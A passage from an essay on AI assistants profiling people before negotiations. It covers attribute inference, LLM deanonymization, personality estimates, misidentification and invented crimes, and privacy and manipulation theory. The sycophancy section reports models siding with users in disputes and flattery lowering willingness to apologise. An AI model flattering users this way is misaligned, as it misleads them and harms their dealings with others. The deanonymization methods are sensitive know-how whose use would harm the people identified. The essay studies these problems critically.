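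Staab and colleagues' profiles were too sensitive to release. Three of the researchers later worked with Hanna Yukhymenko on a public substitute, a set of more than 7,800 Reddit-style comments written by language models playing invented people. The team checked its conclusions against real data. *SPARC* extends the work from writing to transcribed speech, which is plentiful at a company that records its calls with suppliers.

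Another recent test, *InferPriv* (2026), has a model read one outgoing message and make up to three guesses about the writer's private life. Under the test's instructions, the model must not count anything the message already shows, such as a need for transport, as a private attribute, and must not confuse the writer with relatives or other people. Both rules apply to the car sale. The buyer asked twice whether he could have the car this week, so he is in a hurry. An assistant would only be guessing that he can't afford to repair his van, and the van might be his brother's.

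Models can also work out who is behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent to name each person. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52% of them, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were right.

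A user preparing for a negotiation would more likely start from a name and look for that person's anonymous account. Lermen and colleagues tested this too, by matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they set the system so that 90% of its answers were correct, it found about 55% of the accounts. When they raised that to 99%, it found 45%. An older method without language models found 0.1% at either setting.

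The researchers expect most anonymous accounts to be harder to identify than these, because people who link their own LinkedIn page may never have cared about anonymity. People who have written more are also easier to identify. In a separate experiment, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and tried to match them. The system matched 48% of people who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both sets, but only 3% of those who had mentioned one.

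Every person in the LinkedIn test had an account to find, but most counterparties may not. Suppose one counterparty in ten has an account on the forum, and the system names a wrong account equally often for people with and without one. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have an account. The system finds 55 of these accounts and gets about 6 wrong. It also names a wrong account for about 54 of the 900 people who have none. Only 55 of its 115 answers are correct, or just under half, although the system itself has not changed. Lermen and colleagues make the same general point that if few people have a match, any guess is likely to be false.

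### Personality

Most studies of personality inference compare a model's estimate with the person's answers to a questionnaire on the Big Five traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reviews some of the results. Peters and Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's traits from Facebook posts, and the estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. Openness and extraversion were the easiest to predict. Piastra and Catellani got correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 from other texts.

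Another review, *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), found a similar range. Several studies reported correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, but one found almost no relationship except for agreeableness, at 0.25. In one experiment, a chatbot talked to the people it was judging. Its estimates were most accurate, at about 0.45, when its role was to assess their personality, and least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The user's assistant can't interview the sales director about her personality, so it has to rely on what she has written for other purposes.

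A correlation of 0 means two measures are unrelated, and 1 means they match perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the estimate accounts for. The correlation can also show a user how often a tool would correctly label people as above or below average on a trait. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the probability that a label is right is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians.

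| Source of the estimate | Correlation | Differences explained | Label right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written texts, low end | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| Facebook posts, best result | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |
| Chatbot assessing the person it talks to | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| Top of the range in the reviews | 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| Humantic AI's own study | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |

At the top of the range in the reviews, the label is right two thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. In the pricing example, a seller's guess had to be right two thirds of the time before she could trust it fully without harm. The comparison is loose because that example was about what a buyer would pay, but most of the published correlations correspond to lower accuracy than that.

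A label understates the uncertainty about any one person. Suppose a model reads the sales director's posts and scores her as more agreeable than 84% of people, and its scores correlate with the questionnaire at 0.3. The best estimate is then that she would score above about 62% of people on the questionnaire, with a 95% range from about 6% to 98%. The purchasing employee could therefore find her much more or much less accommodating than most people.

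These correlations are still useful to someone who deals with thousands of people. An advertiser who is right 60% of the time can make money overall and loses little from his mistakes. The purchasing employee is dealing with one sales director, and may have to work with her for years after treating her as the wrong type.

Some published figures look much better but measure something different. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* mentions a study in which models' predictions matched human data with an R² above 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match. That study looked at how traits go together across people, such as whether extraverts also tend to be more open, and a model can predict these patterns well while still misjudging most individuals.

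Part of the gap between AI-made profiles and questionnaire results may come from the questionnaires, because people like to present themselves well. Better models may narrow the gap, but they can't infer a trait that the text doesn't reveal. Even a model that predicted someone's answers perfectly might not predict how she behaves when a contract is at stake.

### The wrong person

In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing Google's AI-written summary about him. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), the summary falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault and other offences and was on Canada's sex offender registry. MacIsaac later learned that the claims came from articles about another man in the region with the same surname. Google and the First Nation apologised. MacIsaac has since sued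 Google for $1.5 million. He told CKOM, a Canadian radio station, that he had feared for his safety on stage.

The concert organisers were in much the same position as an assistant's user, because they had a deal with a named person and came across something alarming about him. The articles behind the summary may have been accurate about the other man. The user therefore has to check both that a source exists and that it concerns the right person, by comparing details such as age, town or occupation. A private buyer with a common name offers few such details, and he may never find out why the seller stopped answering.

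### Invented facts

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill a third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. In its complaint to Norway's data protection authority, noyb (2025), a privacy group based in Vienna, points out that the reply also gave the correct home town, Trondheim, and the right number of sons, and that the age gap between the two boys was close to the real one.

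True details make an invented story more believable to the people most likely to check it. A neighbour who knows that Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim might take these details as signs that the rest of the story is true. Similarly, a user who recognises some of the facts in a counterparty's profile may trust the others more.

The evidence for this case has gaps. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* notes that noyb published a screenshot of the reply but not the whole conversation, in which Holmen had already asked about his brother. The outlet couldn't get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to repeat the story. By then, ChatGPT could search the web, which noyb thinks is why the story no longer appears, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. noyb argues that the reply broke the legal duty to keep personal data accurate.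 Ireland's regulator has taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending ten months after filing it.

Web search reduces this kind of error by giving the assistant real pages to draw on, but it also creates more opportunities to connect a person with the wrong events. heise online also describes a court reporter whom ChatGPT falsely described as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. His name appeared alongside the crimes because he had written articles about them. A landlord's name may likewise appear in a tribunal's records because he was a witness or won his case.

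### Stereotypes in place of evidence

If an assistant finds little about someone, it can still fill a profile with what is typical of people of that job, age or background. To prevent this when testing attribute inference, *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model not to guess from stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if the texts don't support a conclusion. The model must also give a reason and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A user who simply asks what a buyer is like gives no such instructions, although their use in the paper doesn't show how often models stereotype.

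Crystal's published weights work this way by design, since the job title "therapist" moves anyone who holds it towards steadiness. Suppose 60% of sales directors are more dominant than average. A tool that calls all of them dominant will be right 60% of the time without having learned anything about any of them. That is about as often as a tool that predicts personality from their Facebook posts. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* criticises many studies for not reporting how common each trait was among the people tested. Without that information, a reader can't tell from a model's accuracy whether it did better than giving everyone the same answer.

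The harm is greatest where the stereotype concerns a group that people already treat unfairly. In the reversed tenancy dispute, a landlord asks whether a tenant who is behind on the rent is likely to pay. The assistant might have no record of her payments but might infer an answer from her name, her neighbourhood or her being a single mother. The landlord would see a prediction about her, but it would be about people who resemble her in some way. He can check by asking which of her own actions the prediction is based on, and if the assistant can't name any, he has learned nothing about her.

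### Only one side of a quarrel

A profile can mislead even if everything in it is true. In the pay talk, the employee may have spent a year telling an assistant about the times her manager ignored her or took credit for her work. She had less reason to mention the time he defended her budget, and he may have supported her at other times without her knowing. Searching won't fill that gap, because most of what happened between them was never written down.

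An assistant often takes the user's side instead of asking how the manager might see the situation. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

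The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. They had 800 Americans recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI in an eight-round chat. The AI endorsed some participants' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, and was critical of the others. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise, take steps to improve things or change their own behaviour. The second effect is modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it followed a single conversation. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute, and both effects were larger.

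One possible reason, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that the flattering replies mentioned or considered the other person's point of view significantly less often. This is unkind and also puts a negotiator at a disadvantage, because in experiments by Galinsky and colleagues, thinking about the other side's interests helped people reach better deals. When participants in Cheng's study wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered.

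The study measures the difference between flattery and criticism, but not between flattery and no advice. It had no neutral version because, in practice, people read neutral replies as mild approval. It recorded what people intended to do about the conflict, but not whether they made up. The AI also did not profile the other person. An assistant that did would have the same one-sided account, and it might turn the employee's anger into a description of her manager's character.

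Users are unlikely to notice the problem by themselves. Participants rated the flattering replies as better, had more trust in the AI that wrote them, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some people that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

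## Whether collecting public facts can violate privacy

Many people think that a profile built from public sources can't violate anyone's privacy. They argue that anyone may read a public fact, and that reading a hundred such facts about a person wrongs them no more than reading one.

In 2014, Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar that scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted people who followed the writer. Nobody told the writers or asked for their consent. Samaritans argued that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue". Within days, members of the public started a petition against the app, and nine days after the launch the charity took it down for good. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use the case to ask whether this argument is sound. Public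 anger at the app doesn't settle the question, since people can be angry about things that wrong nobody.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the argument its best-known defence in 1975. Suppose you own a picture and have a right that others don't look at it. You might invite a visitor to look, make her look, or not mind who looks. You might also leave it where she would have trouble avoiding it, or where nobody could tell that it belonged to anyone. Thomson held that you have waived your right in all of these cases, even the last two, where you never meant anyone to see it, so someone who then looks does not wrong you.

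### Whether the facts are really public

Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can waive a right by accident. They think that if a stranger mistypes an address and his intimate e-mail reaches you, you shouldn't read it or send it on. Similarly, if neighbours argue loudly with the windows open, you can't help hearing that they are arguing, but you can avoid following the details or repeating them. Thomson discussed nearly the same case and thought that stopping to listen would violate no right, though it would be "Not Nice".

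An accident can make a duty impossible to carry out. For example, you can't avoid seeing a picture that is right in front of you. Rumbold and Wilson think you still have every duty you can carry out, such as not describing the picture to others.

People often publish more than they realise. Rumbold and Wilson describe Creepy, a program that downloaded somebody's photos from the web, read the location data phones had added to them, and put the locations on a map. Clusters showed where the person lived and worked. People had posted the photos on purpose, but many didn't know the photos also revealed their home address.

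A user can't always tell what somebody meant to publish, so Rumbold and Wilson limit the duty to information that the user has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. The purchasing employee in the supplier talks can freely read the sales director's conference speech. But if the buyer's bank statement has leaked, the seller in the car sale should not read it, even though anyone can download it. Some facts that anyone can find are therefore not public in the sense the argument needs, but most of what is on a professional's own page is public in that sense.

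### Contextual integrity

Even when people publish something on purpose, they usually have an audience in mind. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* starts from this. On her account, people have privacy when information about them moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from, such as medicine, work or friendship, even if it isn't secret. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor keeps her privacy, but she loses it if the doctor tells her employer.

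*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient. Consent, confidence, purchase and legal compulsion are transmission principles. If any parameter differs from what the norm requires, the flow is on the face of it a violation, even if the other four match.

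Suppose the car buyer posted in a neighbourhood group that his van had broken down and asked for a good mechanic. Suppose also that the manager in the pay talk told his team he would be away on Thursday afternoons for medical treatment, so they could arrange cover.

| Parameter | Car sale: the post | Car sale: the profile | Pay talk: the announcement | Pay talk: the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
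| Subject | The buyer | The buyer | The manager | The manager |
| Sender | The buyer | The seller's assistant | The manager | The employee, then her assistant |
| Recipient | His neighbours | The seller | His team | The assistant, then the employee |
| Type of information | A broken-down van | The van, and a guess at how soon he needs a car | Treatment on Thursdays | The treatment, and a guess at when he will be tired |
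| Transmission principle | To get help from neighbours | Without his knowledge, to get a better price | So that the team can arrange cover | Without his knowledge, to get a rise |

In the car sale, all of Nissenbaum's five parameters except the subject have changed. The pay talk is a harder case because the manager told the employee about the treatment himself. It seems wrong for her to use that knowledge to choose a moment when he is too tired to resist, but the parameters don't include use. Nissenbaum reports that the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged her to add it, and that she is increasingly persuaded. Until she adds it, the theory has to treat the manager's purpose in telling his team as part of the condition on which he told them.

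A practice that breaks a norm may still be justified, because it may be better than the old one. Nissenbaum would compare the two practices by their effects on the interests of the people involved, then on broader values such as fairness and freedom, and finally on the purposes of the setting. For example, if patients fear that their doctors will pass on what they say, they lie or stay away, and medicine works less well. A neighbourhood group exists so that people can ask each other for help. If sellers search it for signs of desperation, people will stop asking, so the objection to using the post still holds after all three comparisons.

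The theory presumes that existing norms are justified, and some of them aren't. Nissenbaum mentions the norm that people don't ask colleagues about their salaries. The employee would like to have this information more than any other before asking for a rise, and keeping it quiet mainly helps the person who sets the pay. Nissenbaum grants that critics may see established norms as whatever suits the powerful, and hopes that comparing interests and purposes will expose such cases, as it probably would here. The employee has a good argument for asking willing colleagues what they earn, but that argument doesn't extend to the manager's treatment.

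There is some evidence that people think about privacy in this way. Nissenbaum cites two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people judged short descriptions of information practices. Their judgements took account of all five parameters, and when a description left one out, different people understood the practice differently. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* says the theory may now be the dominant account of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. The theory is less helpful where no norm has formed. For example, nobody has a settled expectation about what a car seller's assistant may look up. Nissenbaum advises going straight to interests, values and purposes in such cases, but people who agree with her theory can still disagree about those.

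### Reading many facts

The argument's last premise, that reading many facts is no worse than reading one, seems the hardest to dispute. If it's acceptable for the seller to look up the buyer's employer, and acceptable to look up his street, it's hard to see how doing both could be wrong.

Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison that shows how collecting public facts can violate privacy. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. Later, a man tells another guest that he was the first person to confess to the priest. Anyone who hears both remarks can tell that the man is a murderer, though neither remark reveals this alone.

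If ten shoppers each glance into your trolley on a different day, each learns almost nothing about you. Nissenbaum argues that one company recording all ten trolleys is different. It can see what changed between trips, and it still has the record after the shoppers have forgotten.

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, the legal scholar Daniel Solove lists aggregation, or combining pieces of information about a person, as a separate privacy problem. According to his website, TeachPrivacy, the problem is that people gave out the pieces without expecting anyone to learn what they reveal together. So aggregation isn't always wrong. The Open Rights Group's wiki page on Solove's classification, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, gives the example of Amazon using recent purchases to recommend products, which many customers expect and some like.

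The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) is the best-known legal statement of the point. The FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges, convictions and sentences, on more than 24 million people. A CBS reporter and a press freedom group asked for the sheet on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. They wanted only the information that was already on public record somewhere, and argued that Medico therefore had almost no privacy left to protect.

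All nine justices agreed that the FBI could refuse the request. Justice Stevens's opinion rejected the journalists' "cramped notion of personal privacy". It distinguished records that somebody might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country from a computerised summary in one place. It found that Medico had an interest in preserving what the government called the "practical obscurity" of his record. Stevens added that if summaries like this had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for one.

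The ruling is narrower than people sometimes claim. It interprets an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which exists to let citizens see what their government is doing, and a footnote separates that question from whether anyone could sue for invasion of privacy. It covers what the FBI may withhold and doesn't forbid a reporter or a landlord from gathering records at courthouses. The justices mentioned someone deciding whether to rent Medico a house, and held only that the Act was not written for that person's benefit.

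The reasoning also has a weakness that matters more now than in 1989. If records are private because they are hard to find, they become less private once an assistant can find them in minutes, so the technology that threatens the privacy interest also removes it. Stevens gave another reason that avoids this problem. A computer keeps information that "would otherwise have surely been forgotten" long before its subject is 80, when the FBI discarded the sheets. Somebody who stole a car at 19 has an interest in others forgetting it, however easy the record is to find. Nissenbaum argues more simply that what technology makes possible doesn't determine what is morally defensible, so a norm still applies when it becomes easier to break.

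Some people seem to feel the difference too. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a social media case in which AI search tools had assembled information about students. Many commenters knew that their names and universities were public, but felt helpless that a stranger could put everything together. Worried people are probably more likely to comment on such a post, so the study doesn't show how common the feeling is.

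### Conclusions drawn from public facts

Suppose the seller is allowed to collect everything she finds about the buyer. She might still infer something he never published, such as that he is close to bankruptcy. Thomson didn't discuss inferences, but Rumbold and Wilson think her reasoning would cover them. On that reasoning, if you have waived your right over a school photograph, you have also waived it over what people can tell from your expression in it.

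They reject this with the case of Annabel, a famous actress who posts her genetic code online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She has a rare disorder that she keeps secret. Brian, a researcher, works out the diagnosis from the code and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the code but not the diagnosis, so Brian violates her right to privacy. He would not have violated it by announcing the colour of her eyes, because he had no reason to think she wanted to hide that.

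Rumbold and Wilson accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and tried to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told no one. This is awkward because ordinary people make such deductions all the time. They see a colleague dressing better and infer a new relationship, or gather from a family dinner that a sister has lost her job.

Rumbold and Wilson make their view less demanding in several ways. They excuse conclusions that people can't avoid drawing. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, one mouthful of his coq au vin may be enough for you to know that he didn't. Other considerations can also justify an infringement, as when you tell the family about your sister's job so that they can help her. The first excuse rarely applies to somebody using an assistant, because the user chose to ask the question.

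They also exclude judgements of character. Other people decide whether somebody is modest or wise, so it isn't a fact that she can share with some people and withhold from others. This exclusion makes sense in ordinary conversation, but when applied to profiles it oddly leaves the sales director with no privacy claim against a tool that labels her domineering, although personality is among the things such tools most often get wrong.

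Data brokers invented the category "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the country. For privacy, Nissenbaum sees no sharp line between this category and a natural fact like heart disease, because companies use both to decide how to treat people. A personality type that a negotiator uses to decide how hard to push is the same kind of category, so she would question it too.

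Nissenbaum also denies that the norms for a set of facts govern the conclusions drawn from them. Target used purchase records to identify customers who were pregnant. Customers accepted that the shop knew what they had bought, but many were shocked that it could tell they were pregnant. Companies commonly assume that if they may keep purchase records, they may also keep what they infer from them. Nissenbaum thinks it would make more sense to apply the norms for information about pregnancy to the purchases that reveal it, such as vitamins. Taken literally, that would restrict almost everything, since a good enough model can find something sensitive in most shopping lists. Restricting the inference instead would protect customers equally well and still let the shop record its sales.

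Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose regulating inferences directly. An organisation would have to explain in advance why its data are an acceptable basis for an inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an unreasonable inference. The proposal is mainly aimed at companies that analyse data on a large scale, and a woman selling one car won't write a justification, but an assistant could check the same points before answering her. If it guessed from a post about a van that the buyer was nearly bankrupt, the guess would be relevant to her purpose but unreliable. The right to challenge an inference, like an opt-out, is no use to the buyer unless he knows about the guess.

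### Posner's case against concealment

Richard Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, denied that such searches wrong people and thought that they often prevent a wrong. He argued this in *The Right of Privacy* (1977) and, more briefly, in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978).

A seller may not hide a product's defects, and Posner observes that people "sell" themselves as well as their goods. They claim high standards so that others will deal with them, and conceal whatever would spoil the impression. His examples include a worker who hides a serious illness from his employer and a man who doesn't tell his fiancée that he is sterile. The other party needs these facts and would be harmed by not knowing them. Posner thinks others should be free to find out people's faults, though he doesn't think the law should force everyone to confess them. "Few people want to be let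 alone," he writes. He thinks they want to control what others believe. Econlib (2005), an economics site, quotes a later restatement in which he calls it "a species of fraud" to hide information that would make others refuse a deal or demand better terms.

If a landlord tells every new tenant that he returns deposits promptly, but a tribunal has ruled against him four times, his silence about the rulings costs tenants money. Few people would say that a tenant who looks up the rulings has invaded his privacy.

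One objection to Posner's argument is that privacy matters for reasons other than money. *The Humanism of Privacy*, a reader's letter to the magazine that had published the shorter version, called personal privacy a critical individual right and complained that Posner played down human needs. *Posner on privacy*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, points out that this doesn't strictly contradict him, since he was writing only about privacy as a means to other things. But an argument limited in that way can't show that privacy should give way whenever the economics favour disclosure.

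A better reply is to accept his comparison and ask what each party gives the other. A defect in a car makes it worth less to the buyer. A buyer's divorce doesn't change what his money is worth to the seller, so he hides no defect by keeping it private. If he wanted to pay in instalments, she would be relying on his future payments, and a record of unpaid debts would be relevant to what she is getting. Job applicants, tenants and suppliers also promise something they have yet to deliver, so more facts about them bear on the deal.

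Some facts would change the price without bearing on the deal in this sense. The buyer's need for a car by Monday doesn't affect what the seller receives, but she could charge more if she knew. Posner's later phrase about people who would "demand better terms" covers both this case and hidden defects. But hiding a defect makes the other side pay for something they don't get, while a person who hides his urgency only avoids paying extra for something he does get.

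Posner comes close to this distinction. He says that a "shrewd bargainer" needn't tell the other side what he thinks the goods are worth, because he has spent effort on finding out and wouldn't bother if he had to share the answer. That reason protects a dealer who has studied the market, but it gives less protection to a man whose van has broken down, since he learned of his own need without effort. But Posner's argument for allowing searches covers only facts that bear on how people present themselves, openly or by implication, and the man hasn't claimed to be in no hurry. So the theory doesn't clearly allow or forbid the search in the car sale. Courts have had similar trouble with silence in contract cases. Wonnell (1991), in *The Structure of a General Theory of Nondisclosure*, notes that they have often distinguished between a buyer's silence and a seller's, and between facts intrinsic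 to the thing sold and facts extrinsic to it.

Posner also opposed eavesdropping, even though it uncovers a great deal. If people knew anybody might be listening, they would speak more formally and say less, and the listeners would soon learn little. He thought casual prying was different because hardly anyone would change how they lived to thwart a nosy acquaintance, but he admitted that the difference was one of degree. A quick search of everything a person has ever posted is closer to eavesdropping than to asking around, and people can defeat it quite easily by posting less. If they do, Posner's reasoning counts against the search.

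### A tenant's illness

The theories give different answers when a fact is public, sensitive and plainly relevant. Suppose a tenant is two months behind on her rent. She tells her landlord that she will be back at work by spring and will pay him then, and he asks an assistant whether to wait. The tenant's sister, with her agreement, has set up a public fundraising page that gives the tenant's full name, describes her cancer treatment and asks for help with living costs. The assistant concludes from the dates on the page that the tenant probably won't work before autumn.

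Thomson would say the landlord violated no right, because the page is open to everyone. Posner's case for the landlord is even stronger than his case for the car seller, because the tenant is asking for credit and the page suggests that the date she named is wrong. Solove's account of aggregation and the Supreme Court's idea of practical obscurity give the tenant little help, since the landlord found everything on one page with one search.

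Nissenbaum would object because the sister was writing to possible donors, and the landlord would be using the page to decide whether to evict. If landlords read such pages for this purpose, sick people would be afraid to ask for help. Rumbold and Wilson would probably say that the landlord may know of the illness, because the tenant agreed to publish it, but that a forecast of her recovery would infringe her right to privacy, because she didn't publish one and would hardly want him to have it. The money he stands to lose might justify the infringement. Wachter and Mittelstadt would care that nobody can reliably predict a patient's return to work from a fundraising page.

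The landlord may not need the forecast. Nissenbaum says building owners expect tenants to tell them about their finances, and gives this as an ordinary example of an appropriate flow of information. He could ask the tenant for a letter from her employer, or proof of what she can pay each month, and agree a plan on that basis. He would then know what he needs to about the rent without learning anything about the cancer. If she refuses to show him anything, Posner would let him search, while Nissenbaum would still ask why a page written for donors should be open to him.

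## When tailored advice becomes manipulation

A user can use fairly obtained information unfairly. The employee in the pay talk would do this if she timed her request for a rise to catch her manager when he was tired from medical treatment. Many people would call that *manipulation*, which roughly means influence that bypasses somebody's judgement or exploits a weakness in it. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, and the one chosen affects what an assistant may suggest.

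### Persuasion, pressure and deception

If the seller in the car sale shows her buyer the service record, she persuades him in the sense philosophers usually mean, by giving him a reason to buy and letting him judge it. If another buyer is due at four o'clock and she says the first to decide will get the car, she puts him under pressure, because he could lose the car by waiting. If she invents the other buyer, she deceives him, and the lie might amount to fraud. Pressure becomes coercion when it is so strong that no reasonable person would resist it.

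Psychologists use "persuasion" more broadly, for any change in attitude that a message causes. So when a message persuades people in an experiment, that doesn't show whether it gave them good reasons.

Manipulation falls somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision 2026) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including exaggerating the advantages of a choice, making somebody doubt her own judgement, nagging and sulking. Some of these are tricks and others are forms of pressure, so it is hard to say what makes them all manipulation. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers most of the list but doesn't explain what the two methods have in common.

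### Three accounts of manipulation

Nissenbaum's theory of privacy doesn't treat the use of information separately, but an account of manipulation she co-wrote does. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same authors, opens with the discovery that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". A teenager can recognise an advert without being able to see why it appeared at that moment. The authors think the main harm is to people's ability to make their own decisions, rather than to their finances.

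The usual objection is that a lot of manipulation isn't hidden. People generally notice when somebody nags them or tries to make them feel guilty. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor what he wants.

Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In his 1996 account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should be on what matters most to the decision. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these standards. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this account as the most influential and specifies that the standards are the manipulator's own, so a man who spreads a false rumour he believes is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers,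 such as Jason Hanna, think manipulation depends on whether the belief or emotion is actually faulty.

Nagging is a problem for this account too, because a parent who gives in may have no false beliefs and no misplaced emotions. Noggle took up the problem in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). His latest answer, from 2025, is that tricks and pressure both work by causing mistakes. A trick makes people think or feel the wrong thing, while pressure makes them act against their better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains to be seen whether this explanation of pressure will convince people.

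Michael Klenk argues that someone manipulates if he influences another person without caring whether his method shows that person a reason to do what he wants. He doesn't have to lie, hide anything or wish anyone harm. A salesman who compliments every customer because compliments sell would fit this description, as would software that tries out thousands of messages and keeps the ones that work. The account may be too broad, though. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation, even though a smart suit is little evidence of how somebody works from day to day.

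### Four facts from one profile

Suppose an assistant gives the purchasing employee in the supplier talks four facts about the sales director. She prefers short written offers, she must close the deal before the quarter ends, she doubts her own competence, and her husband died recently. All four are true, and the employee did nothing wrong in learning them. He could use most of these facts in more than one way, so the definitions have to be applied to each tactic.

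| Fact | Tactic | Hidden influence | Trickery | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short written offers | Send a one-page offer | No | No | No |
| Must close before the quarter ends | Offer to sign in time in return for a lower price | No | No | No |
| Must close before the quarter ends | Reply slowly so that she gets nervous | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Doubts her own competence | Act surprised at her figures so that she accepts his | Yes | Yes | Yes |
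| Recently bereaved | Raise the hardest terms when she is exhausted | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

A one-page offer isn't manipulation on any of the three accounts. The sales director may not know why he kept it short, but the short format exploits no weakness and makes the terms easier to judge. It would be different if he kept it to one page so that she wouldn't notice a missing warranty.

The offer to sign before the quarter ends is also fair on all three accounts. He makes it openly, and signing in time is worth something to her, so he is giving her a real reason to accept. He benefits from her deadline, but the deadline weakens her bargaining position without affecting how well she reasons.

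The accounts disagree about whether he manipulates her if he replies slowly on purpose. The influence is hidden, because she can't see why he is slow, but it exploits a weakness in her judgement only if she panics rather than merely runs out of time. On Noggle's account of trickery, the delay doesn't put her in a faulty state of mind, because she is right to worry about missing the quarter. If he explained the delay by inventing a boss on holiday, he would be giving her a false belief. Klenk would call even the unexplained delay manipulative, since it shows her no reason to accept his terms and he chose it only because it works.

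Acting surprised at her figures counts as manipulation under all three accounts. She notices his surprise, but not that he chose this tactic because she doubts herself. He also wants her to trust her figures less than he thinks she should, and his surprise is no evidence of whether they are right. If he thought the figures were wrong, telling her so and explaining why would be ordinary persuasion. Knowing that she doubts herself, he could also help her by sending his calculations in a form she can check.

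A claim that the sales director doubts her own competence would probably be an inference, and it might be false. A mistake wouldn't excuse the employee on Noggle's account, because Noggle defines manipulation as an attempt. Even if the director were perfectly confident, the employee would still have tried to undermine her.

Most people would find using her bereavement the worst tactic, but it fits the trickery account less well than the false surprise does. The employee didn't cause her grief and tells her nothing untrue, but he has timed the meeting so that she will pay less attention to the terms than they deserve. On the trickery account, that is manipulation only if choosing the time counts as making her attention fall short. Some philosophers would say it doesn't, because they distinguish changing a person's circumstances from interfering with her mind. Claudia Mills, for example, calls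 only the second manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on how clear this distinction is, since Iago deceived Othello partly by leaving a handkerchief where it would mislead him. The tactic is more clearly manipulation on the other two accounts, because the employee is covertly exploiting her exhaustion, and her exhaustion is no reason for her to accept his terms.

He could also use what he knows about her bereavement to postpone the meeting or give her an extra week to read the contract. She might never learn why, but this would not be manipulation under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, because it doesn't exploit anything. A rule against ever using sensitive facts would prevent this kindness too.

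### Whether personal information makes AI more persuasive

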